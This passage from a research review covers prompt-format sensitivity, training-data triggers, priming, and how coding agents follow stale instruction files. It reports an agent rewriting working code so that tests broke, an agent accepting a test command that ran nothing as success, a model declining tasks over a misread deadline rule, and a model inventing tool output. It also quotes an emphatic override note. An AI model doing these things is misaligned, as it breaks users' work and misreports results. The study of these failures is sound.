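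The format of a question also affects the vector. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that open-ended and multiple-choice questions about the same concept produced nearly unrelated function vectors. This is compatible with the result on 20 layouts, because a vector from one format can work in another that would have produced a different vector. Opielka and colleagues also built "concept vectors" from heads that encode a concept more consistently, and these changed less between formats. The models therefore represented the shared meaning, but the signal with the strongest effect on their answers depended on the format.

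### Two prompts with the same meaning

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why equivalent prompts lead to different answers. Two such prompts give the model different hidden states, h₀ and h₁. The gradient at h₀, written ∇, is a list of slopes: for each number in the hidden state, it gives how fast the log probability of a chosen token y rises as that number increases. A first-order Taylor expansion treats these slopes as constant over the short distance from h₀ to h₁:

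log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ · (h₁ − h₀)

The dot means that we multiply matching entries and add the results. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the difference, within this approximation:

|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, treated as an arrow in space. If the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), its length is 0.5. A change of (3, 4) has length 5 and shifts the log probability by 2.5, the most the bound allows. A change of (4, −3) has the same length but does not shift the log probability at all, so a large bound does not guarantee a large difference.

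Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart, while an image classifier gathers similar pictures together. The comparison is uneven because they rescaled the image vectors to length 1, which limits the distance between any two to 2. A distance of 70 may also be too large for a straight-line approximation.

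They then overwrote one prompt's hidden state with the other's. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability on a set of science questions fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73 three-quarters of the way through. The last result reduces the difference in probability from a factor of about 12 to about 2. This confirms that the difference passes through the hidden state, but copying one state over another was almost certain to bring the outputs closer.

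They found that in nine of the 11 models, the choice among 12 templates explained more of the variation in the next token's logit, the raw score z(v) that softmax turns into a probability, than the choice of question did. This is weak evidence that layout matters more than content, for two reasons. First, the templates differed in how clearly they called for a letter, since some ended with "Answer:" or a request for a letter and others stopped after the last option. Second, a template that raises the logits of A, B, C and D by the same amount doesn't change which option the model prefers, so the choice of template can explain most of the variation in logits without affecting the answer.

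### Accidental triggers from training

The Taylor expansion describes how a change of format spreads through a model but doesn't explain why a particular format makes some responses more likely. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these effects to training data. Developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. If a collection also has a distinctive style, the model can learn to associate that style with the behaviour.

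The researchers studied Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose training data is public. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, 85% of them in a single collection of programming problems. Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions about other subjects with code. In terms of the latent-task theory, formal vocabulary had become evidence for a programming task. Xie and colleagues' assumption about separators excludes this kind of link between surface form and task.

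Such links can reduce accuracy. One collection of mathematics problems often used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of its answers used the Python tool SymPy. Adding LaTeX to other mathematics problems made Tülu 3 use SymPy 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it couldn't run the tool and made up the output. In another test, the researchers rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of a data-extraction task, with phrases such as "You will be shown". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2 7B, which had different training, hardly changed.

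To establish the cause, Murray and colleagues retrained models on altered data. About 250 of the original examples corrected false claims, such as the one in a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 had learned to reject true claims in the same form, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the corrections or adding true claims with proper answers made this error less common.

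Commercial models from late 2025 had similar faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the correct sum in "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never when the question was "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The models' training data is not public, so the researchers could not trace the cause. Because the researchers used an automated search for failures, their results provide little evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

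One result suggests how a presence effect could arise. When Murray and colleagues put earlier exchanges before a question about an invention, Tülu 3 rejected true claims less often, even if those exchanges were unrelated to inventions or were corrections of false claims. They suspect that the added text made the prompt less like the short questions from which the model had learned the habit. Anthropic's published system prompts also greatly reduced such failures in Claude models. But those prompts describe the desired behaviour in detail, and the comparison had no placebo, so the benefit could come from their content.

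### Priming with words and sentences

In *Automatic or Controlled?*, a study of repetition priming from August 2026, 15 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters sorted nouns into living and nonliving things. Each noun appeared four times, with between 1 and 15 other words in between, and the earlier answers stayed in the prompt. The score compares the log probabilities of the two answers:

priming = (log p(right) − log p(wrong)) at a later exposure − the same difference at the first exposure

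By the fourth exposure, priming in the seven base models was between 5.0 and 6.9, so the odds of the right answer had risen by a factor of roughly 150 to 1,000. The effect was just as strong after a long gap. In most of the eight instruction-tuned models, it was weaker and faded as the gap grew, and in two of them repetition made the right answer less likely. In a matching experiment with 40 people, the effect also faded, but repetition always helped.

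Most of the base models' gain came from the earlier answers. When the researchers replaced those answers with dots, only about 15% of the gain remained, and repetition became harmful in most instruction-tuned models. So even here, repeating a word helped much less than the information beside it.

The researchers also found that base models showed more priming for words whose earlier appearances received more attention. This is only a correlation, as with Tang and colleagues' attention weights, so they disabled the ten attention heads most closely linked to the effect. Priming in the LLaMA 3 base model fell from 6.89 to 2.62, compared with 6.12 when they disabled ten random heads. In the instruction-tuned version, disabling the linked heads made little difference (2.05 and 1.97). Results from base models may therefore be a poor guide to the instruction-tuned models that people use.

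Structural priming is the tendency to reuse a recent sentence pattern. After "I gave a book to her", a speaker is more likely to use the same pattern than to say "I gave her a book", although the two mean the same. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, extracted vectors from sentences of each pattern and added them to Llama models at the verb of a new sentence. They report detailed results for Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers. From layer 15 onwards, the vectors shifted the model towards the pattern they came from for all 22 verbs, so the form of a sentence alone can influence the form of the model's output.

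An unexpected pairing of verb and pattern primes people more strongly than an expected one, and earlier work found the same in language models that read the sentences. The inserted vectors did not reproduce this effect. Zhou and colleagues took the vectors only from the verb, so the effect may arise later in the sentence, or a single added vector may be too simple to capture it.

The theme of a passage can also influence what a model writes in a later task. *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, either an evocative passage or a neutral technical text, then some unrelated material, and finally a creative task such as inventing a name. The passage's theme moderately influenced the models' responses. Because the comparison text was also ordinary prose, this effect came from what the passage was about.

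### Interventions, correlations and instruction files

Most of these studies report both interventions and correlations. An intervention tests the effect of changing a model's internals, training or prompt. A correlation shows only that two measurements vary together or that two representations are similar.

| Study | Interventions | Correlations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Changing the structure of artificial training text | None central to the argument |
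| Hendel and colleagues; Todd and colleagues | Inserting vectors | Similarity of vectors, or the words they resemble |
| Davidson and colleagues | Replacing heads' outputs and inserting vectors | Overlap between the two sets of heads |
| Opielka and colleagues | Identifying the heads that drive answers | Similarity of vectors between formats |
| Liu and Chu | Changing templates and overwriting hidden states | Link between the bound and a score for prompt sensitivity |
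| Murray and colleagues | Changing question styles and training data | Matches between a model's errors and its training data |
| *Automatic or Controlled?* | Removing earlier answers and disabling heads | Link between attention and priming |
| Zhou and colleagues | Inserting and editing vectors | None central to the argument |

None of these studies tested an instruction file or a coding agent. The closest is Murray and colleagues' test with system prompts, which measured only behaviour. A direct test could record a model's hidden states while it reads curated rules, random rules and irrelevant text, and then insert each set of states into runs without rules. Context priming predicts that the states from curated and random rules would help equally. But an agent writes thousands of tokens and reads many files after its instructions, so a vector that works for one-word answers might have little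 effect on a whole programming task.

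## What deployed instruction files and system prompts show

Thousands of public projects now contain instruction files, so researchers can study what developers write and how well it stays up to date. Old files offer a natural test of context priming, because an outdated instruction can do harm only if its content has an effect. An agent that runs a command from an outdated instruction, or follows one to write code in a style the project has abandoned, is responding to that content.

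### What developers write

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 projects. About 76% of the files covered testing, 71% gave implementation details and 68% described the architecture. Few contained rules about security or performance.

Other studies look at rules for code editors with a built-in model, such as Cursor. According to its documentation page, *Rules*, Cursor puts the text of a rule at the start of the model's context. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2025) sorted the Cursor rules of 401 projects into conventions, guidelines, project information, directives to the model and examples.

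Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, split 325 rule files from 83 projects into 7,310 separate rules.

| Category | Example | Share of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Use capitals and underscores for constants | 26.3% |
| Workflow and project management | One package per directory | 26.0% |
| Architecture and design | Follow the official AWS documentation | 18.5% |
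| Quality assurance | Never build database queries by joining text | 17.7% |
| The model's own conduct | Answer directly, without a preamble | 11.5% |

They also asked 99 developers to rate 25 kinds of rule from 1 to 5. Descriptions of the system's architecture had the highest average rating (4.25) but made up only 2.7% of the rules. Workflow conventions were the most common kind, at 9.3%, but had one of the lower ratings. The narrow range of average ratings (3.61 to 4.25) makes this mismatch less striking, as does the fact that a developer can often describe an architecture in one sentence but needs many lines for the steps of a workflow.

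Few developers write every rule by hand. In the survey, 72% said they have a model draft the rules and then refine them, and 38% said they adapt rules from other projects or templates. Under the strict form of context priming, a copied file should work as well as one written for the project. But one respondent included a special title for the user in the rules to detect when the model had lost part of its context, which makes sense only if the content of the rules matters.

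### Why developers change their rules

Cai and colleagues asked developers what prompts them to change a rule, and 78% chose correcting the model's errors. But the projects' histories contained 1,540 changes, and of the 504 with a clear reason, only 6% were corrections. Developers more often extended the rules to new parts of the project (29%) or added background information (27%).

The researchers suggest that errors are more memorable than routine additions. The two figures also measure different things. The survey let people pick several answers, so a developer who corrects one error and makes ten routine additions would still choose "correction". In the histories, the researchers excluded two-thirds of the changes as unclear, and a developer who adds a rule after a frustrating session may not record why.

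Cai and colleagues also used a model to check whether projects followed 160 rules before and after developers added or edited them. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%, but it was already 76% in the commits that changed the rules. The researchers acknowledge that developers may have corrected the code themselves at the same time, so the rise doesn't show that a model read the rules and acted on their content.

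### How the text ages

Instruction files tend to grow. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study of 1,867 projects in which instruction files grew by an average of 226% over their lifetimes, and saw similar growth in a personal project, where the main instruction file went from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. Much of the text moved into skills after the file's length was capped, but the total across all files still tripled in six weeks, to 15,122 words.

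Some of these rules may no longer be needed, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 mostly avoided this project's old mistakes even without the fixes. But the evidence that written rules are no longer needed comes from three runs of one task, which removed a rule telling the agent to check the newest log entry before quoting a decision. In another task where it avoided the old mistake, the experiment removed only an automatic check and left a written ban on em-dashes in place.

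A rule can also become false. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared instruction files from 3,346 projects with the code. They checked 41,090 mentions of a file or folder and could not find 5.3% of the paths. In a sample of the missing ones, only 42% were real errors, since many of the rest were examples or not paths in the project at all. The estimated error rate is therefore:

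5.3% × 0.42 ≈ 2.2%

An earlier study by Treude and Baltes flagged possibly outdated references in 23% of projects. The two results are compatible, because a project counts towards the 23% if a single reference looks wrong, and some of those flags are probably false alarms. When code moved, developers or their agents fixed 61% of the outdated paths, usually in the same commit. The rest tended to stay wrong for months.

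Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were much less accurate. The code already broke 33 of 184 such rules (18%) on the day someone wrote them. For 26 of the 33, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One file banned a data-handling library from part of a program that already used it in 107 places. Ghimire and Damian conclude that such rules often describe the architecture a team wants.

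These comparisons show how often files are wrong, but not how agents respond to the errors. Ghimire and Damian examined 7,480 later commits that could have broken a rule. Commits with signs of an agent's help broke one 0.29% of the time, compared with 0.16% for other commits, but the difference is based on 14 cases and isn't significant. Even a reliable difference wouldn't show what effect the rules had, because the study didn't compare these projects with similar ones that lacked rules.

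### Agents that act on outdated lines

The evidence that agents act on outdated statements comes from experiments. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the existing code disagreed. In some projects, for example, the file specified `print` for messages while every module used `logging`, and in others the two were reversed. Each kind of convention appeared in both directions, so a model's own preference could not explain the results.

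Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project. Their choices matched the outdated instruction file 90.1% of the time and the existing code 4.2% of the time. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs. Codex changed working code to agree with the file in 20 of 80 runs, which broke the project's own tests 17 times. Outdated content can thus reduce task success as well as change an agent's style.

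Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%, and all the tests passed. Since the added sentence reversed the agents' behaviour, it must work through its meaning. Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to training that ranks instructions above tool output, which is how the agent reads the code. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by delivering the same rule as tool output.

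Their sentence also has a drawback that the experiment could not detect, because the file was always the outdated source. Some of the teams that Ghimire and Damian studied were phasing out a library that their code still used. An agent given this sentence would keep using that library.

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) used real outdated lines from three open-source projects. They asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix bugs with each line left as it was, with its path corrected, or with the line removed. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

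| Outdated line | Left in place | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command that runs the tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a source file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The outdated and corrected lines differed only in the path, so content caused the differences between the first two columns. The third line had no effect because none of the tasks required the file it named. This fits the earlier finding that an instruction matters most when it supplies something the task needs.

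The outdated lines hardly changed task success, and agents fixed the bug in 724 of 732 runs. Counting only fixed bugs would miss the harm these lines did to testing. The old test command pointed to an empty location and ran no tests, and the way agents shortened its output made the failure look like a success. Claude Sonnet 5.5 first checked its repair with a command that tested nothing in 19 of 40 runs with the outdated command, and in none with the corrected one.

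Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically needed 5.8 tool calls with the correct command and 7.8 with either the outdated command or none, so the whole saving came from the correct content. This result is tentative because it would not remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons and because Claude Haiku 5.5's runs varied too much to show any difference. No agent corrected the instruction file in any run.

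Mehtiyev and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues that included a condition without a written standard. Agents chose the better way of writing code in 100% of decisions when the standard agreed with the existing code, in 33% with no standard, and in 0% when the standard prescribed the worse way. If having any written standard made agents more careful, both standards should have helped.

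A mishap in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's project supports the same conclusion. One skill included an instruction for agents to postpone non-essential work when a deadline was close. The tests used old copies of the project but the computer's current date, so deadlines that had seemed distant looked imminent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined the task in 7 of 30 runs.

### One model under two system prompts

System prompts for chatbots are harder to check, because many of their rules describe the manner in which the chatbot should respond. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a conference paper posted in September 2026, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited an agent from a randomised trial. The agent, which ran on the now outdated GPT-4o, helped young adults think about their careers over four sessions. The trial ran twice with the same activities, and its organisers rewrote the system prompt in between.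 The researchers coded 17,930 messages using language models they had checked against human coders.

| Behaviour | First prompt | Result | Second prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies of at most two sentences | Be concise | 24% | Use one or two sentences | 72% |
| Giving advice | Offer suggestions | 20% | No mention | 8% |
| Praise or approval | Don't overdo it | 84% | Don't approve automatically | 52% |
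| Challenging the user | No mention | 1.1% | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% |
| Several questions at once | Ask one at a time | 39% | No such rule | 42% |
| Scripted ending (share of sessions) | Required | 97% | Required | 98% |

The agent mostly kept to the sentence limit and the scripted ending. It almost never challenged anyone, although the second prompt included an instruction to do so, and more than half of the participants in that study were never challenged. It also praised people about equally often whether they were exploring options, describing a problem or giving a minimal answer. Nepal and colleagues conclude that developers should write rules they can check from the transcript, such as at most one phrase of praise per reply.

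The agent didn't always follow rules, even those that were easy to check. It often ignored the instruction to ask one question at a time, and only 7% of sessions under the first prompt reached the required 15 responses from the user. Compliance also declined during a session. Early on, 82% of replies kept to the second prompt's sentence limit, but only 62% did after the fifteenth turn.

The comparison between the prompts is only descriptive. The first study recruited students from one metropolitan area and the second a national online sample, so the participants changed along with the prompt. The prompts also differed in many rules at once, and neither study ran the agent without a prompt. Replies were shorter under an explicit limit, as we would expect if content matters, but the change in participants could also have shortened them. The figures for challenges are uncertain because human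 coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge.

### Developers' advice and the evidence for it

Xu and Wu note that Anthropic, in its documentation, asks Claude Code users to review their instruction files periodically and remove outdated lines. The experiments on stale files support this advice, though correcting a line works better than deleting it. Agents still guessed the old folder in a quarter of runs after the component instructions were removed.

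The guides that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites, including Anthropic's, recommend keeping the main file short and putting the rest in skills. The evidence for this is mixed. Cai and colleagues cite work by McMillan, apparently the 1,650-session experiment, in which a file's length and structure had a negligible effect on compliance. Eliav showed that a model is less likely to follow every rule as the number of rules grows, so cutting rules may help even if cutting words doesn't. But a rule moved into a skill can have no effect if the model doesn't open the skill, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely opened the skills that Giampieri's project listed.

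Published evidence gives little reason to expect headings or tags to have much effect. McMillan's result on structure supports this, and Eliav found that models followed nearly the same share of rules in Markdown as in plain text. OpenAI's Codex CLI wraps the instruction file in a tag named INSTRUCTIONS, but Xu and Wu did not test the agent without the tag.

Anthropic's Claude Code introduces the instruction file with an emphatic note that includes the words "IMPORTANT: These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex adds no such note, yet it followed the outdated files slightly more often than Claude Code (93.9% against 86.4%). An agent can therefore follow the file without the emphasis, but the two agents ran different models, so the comparison can't show whether it helps Claude. Geng and colleagues found that override commands strongly influenced which of two conflicting requests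 a model carried out, but such commands also specify what takes priority, so their effect may come from their content rather than their emphasis.

Ghimire and Damian cite a census of popular projects in which 74% of directives came without a reason. In the experiment by Tsuchida and colleagues, adding a reason helped one model, hurt another and barely affected the other two, so the results don't support adding reasons in general. A reason could still help in ways that compliance with a single rule doesn't measure. For example, an agent told that the team is phasing out a library would know why the existing code breaks the rule.

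Anthropic recommends hooks, which are programs that run automatically and can block an action, for limits that an agent must never cross. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's small-scale results support this. One hook blocked all four attempts to overwrite a project's shared history by force, but it also blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command.
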